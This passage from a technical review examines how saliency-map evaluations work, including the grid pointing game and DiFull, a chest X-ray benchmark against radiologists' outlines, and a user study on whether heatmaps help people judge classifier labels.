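Their starting point was the grid pointing game, which Böhle and Schiele had used in earlier work. It joins $n \times n$ images of different classes into one large image and makes a map for each class. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for cell $x_i$ is

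$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Despite its name, the grid pointing game measures mass share, here the fraction of the map's total positive value that falls in the target class's cell. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid, or 0.25 on the 2 by 2 grids that Rao and colleagues used. The cells are all the same size, so the chance level is the same for every class. Using cells as regions also means that nobody has to draw boxes.

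The score assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the class. To make this more likely, Rao and colleagues used only images the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence. High confidence doesn't guarantee it, because a softmax probability depends on differences between class scores. Say an image of one dog breed gets a probability of 0.99 for that breed and 0.009 for a similar one, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.001 equally. The similar breed's score is then 4.7 below the correct breed's but 9.1 above that of every other class, so the image contains plenty of evidence for the wrong breed.

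In a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners, Rao and colleagues found that the second dog's features affected the score for the first dog's breed, even though the network classified each dog correctly on its own. An occlusion map that highlights both dogs is therefore correct, but it gets a lower score in the grid pointing game for highlighting the second dog.

They therefore built a stricter test, DiFull. It passes each cell separately through the convolutional layers and then through its own classification head, the last part of the network, which computes the class scores. No pixel outside a cell can influence that cell's scores, so any attribution there is certainly an error. They also put images of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears. A milder version, DiPart, processes the grid as a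 whole but lets each head use only the outputs centred over its own cell, so some influence can cross the borders. The two versions gave very similar results.

Each method produced 2,000 maps per test. On the grid pointing game, gradient methods applied to the image did little better than a uniform map, and Grad-CAM at its usual last layer did well. On DiFull, the gradient methods were nearly perfect. Grad-CAM did worse than on the grid pointing game because it highlighted both images of the repeated class, though only one could affect the score. RISE did poorly on both tests.

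The gradient methods pass DiFull by construction, because a disconnected pixel has a derivative of exactly zero. They would pass even if their values inside the right cell were noise. The test can prove that a map is wrong but not that it is right because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't check whether the attribution within a cell is correct.

Grad-CAM fails because it averages the gradients over the whole grid and applies the resulting weights everywhere, so a pattern that counts in one cell is highlighted in the other too. If the map splits evenly between the two copies, it scores 0.5, twice the chance level, even though half of its total is misplaced. In an ordinary photograph with two dogs, the pointing game would miss this error because it would count a peak on either dog as a hit.

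Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's lead on the grid pointing game came from the layer it explains. When integrated gradients explained the same last layer, the two methods scored about the same. Blurring the image-level maps of integrated gradients also raised their score. With a blurring window 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels, these maps outscored Grad-CAM on VGG11. On DiFull, the same blurring lowered the score slightly because it spread attribution across the borders between cells. A setting that improves one localisation score can therefore introduce errors that are provable on another test.

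### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

For medical images, researchers can at least compare a saliency method with people doing the same marking task. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, using 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covering ten findings such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. To provide a human benchmark, three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

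The study used two scores, mean IoU and hit rate. For mean IoU, each map was turned into a mask with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates the values into a high and a low group. The hit rate is the pointing game score, and for the radiologists, the point they chose takes the place of the map's peak. The study included only X-rays on which the classifier had detected the finding, so that the classifier's misses would not count against the maps.

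Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network did best overall. The table compares it with the three radiologists.

| Comparison with the radiologists | Mean IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | about a quarter | 29% |
| Largest shortfall (lung lesions) | 76% | 66% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |

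The two scores differ most clearly on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), where Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by IoU but not by hit rate. This is probably partly because radiologists agree more on where a finding is than on where its edges are. Their best mean IoU with the reference outlines was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, but their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings. An IoU of 1 is therefore not a realistic target, and a method can beat the radiologists' IoU on findings with vague edges without being better at locating them.

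The two scores can differ widely on a single image. In one example from Saporta and colleagues, the Grad-CAM mask has an IoU of only 0.078 with the reference outline, but the peak is still a hit. In another, a radiologist's outline has an IoU of 0.682, but the representative point is a miss. They recommend reporting both scores.

Choosing the threshold differently did not change the overall result. With the threshold that gave the best IoU on separate validation images, Grad-CAM was again worse on five findings and better on two.

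The classifier's accuracy was a poor predictor of either score. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, it ranked a random X-ray with a device above a random one without in 97% of cases. Yet Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 0.16 and a hit rate of 0.36, while the radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. The classifier may have used something else in the image, such as other signs that a patient was seriously ill. The maps may also have been too coarse. Saporta and colleagues report that a Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, so a peak can be in the right cell and still miss a thin tube.

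Grad-CAM also did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings. Its IoU rose by an estimated 0.57 from the smallest to the largest example of a finding. Some of this increase may come from the metric, since the IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the region.

Saporta and colleagues also report that IoU was higher when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use when confidence is high. But they emptied the mask whenever the predicted probability was below a chosen level. An empty mask has an IoU of 0 with any outline, so this step creates some of the correlation. The hit rate, which they tested without this step, was related to confidence for only four of the ten findings.

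A low score on a chest X-ray can come from a classifier that uses the wrong part of the image, a saliency method that misrepresents a sound classifier, or both. Users might therefore reject a sound classifier because of a bad map. A high score can also mislead. Enlarged hearts are in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a fixed patch over the heart would overlap well with the heart outlines but carry no information about the classifier.

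Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presented the study as a test of how reliably saliency methods identify diseases, but the experiment tested the classifier and the maps together. It supports Saporta and colleagues' warning that saliency maps should not be used to judge whether a classifier uses the right part of an image. That warning is narrower than the title, which suggests that the maps were at fault.

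### Whether high-scoring maps help people

A score against an expected region could still be useful if it predicted how much a map helps its users. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence, then judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or one from Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbation method. Others saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

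In a control that bears directly on the bat argument, some participants got a heatmap from a program that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph and has no access to the classifier.

The photographs came from ImageNet and from a subset of it with 120 dog breeds. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. The table gives the participants' average accuracy in per cent.

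| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and prominent-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so maps of the classifier were no more useful than a heatmap unrelated to it. On dogs, extremal perturbation did significantly worse than both the unrelated heatmap and no map at all.

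The heatmaps look better if the results for unaltered ImageNet photographs are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs in practice. With this weighting, the classifier alone, accepting its own labels above a confidence cut-off, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

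Nguyen and colleagues used the 150 unaltered, correctly labelled photographs in each collection for the correlations. They scored each Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation map against the annotated box by the pointing game with its 15-pixel margin, by IoU, and by whether a box drawn around the thresholded map had an IoU above 0.5. They then correlated each score with the accuracy of the people who had seen the map.

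| Maps | IoU | Pointing game | Box with IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM on dogs, and extremal perturbation on both collections | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even at the highest correlation, IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. Many participants judged the label correctly even when the map's IoU was below 0.2. This is unsurprising, because people can usually confirm a label such as "teapot" from the photograph alone.

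Measurement noise probably weakened the correlations. In the ImageNet part, 161 participants gave 30 scored answers each, spread over 450 images and five conditions, so only about two people judged each image in each condition. If the images' true accuracies averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, two answers per image would shrink a true correlation of 0.35 to the observed 0.22. Noise of that size can't fully explain the weak correlations, since a true correlation of 0.8 would still have appeared as about 0.5.

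The choice of images is a more serious limit. Every label in the correlation analysis was correct, so the right answer was always "yes". The correlations measure whether a well-placed map makes people more willing to accept a correct label, not whether it helps them catch the classifier's mistakes. Misclassified images had no suitable box, because the annotated box marks the true class, not the predicted one.

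Nguyen and colleagues also caution that participants worked online with only brief training and differed in how much they already knew about the classes. A follow-up with machine learning researchers also favoured similar images over Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%, but it had only 11 participants.

The altered dog photographs show why the missing cases matter. The label on these photographs was always wrong, and participants who saw a heatmap or similar images tended to accept it more often than those who saw only the confidence. The heatmaps often highlighted a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes breeds. Such a map can score well against a box around the dog and still make a wrong label more convincing.
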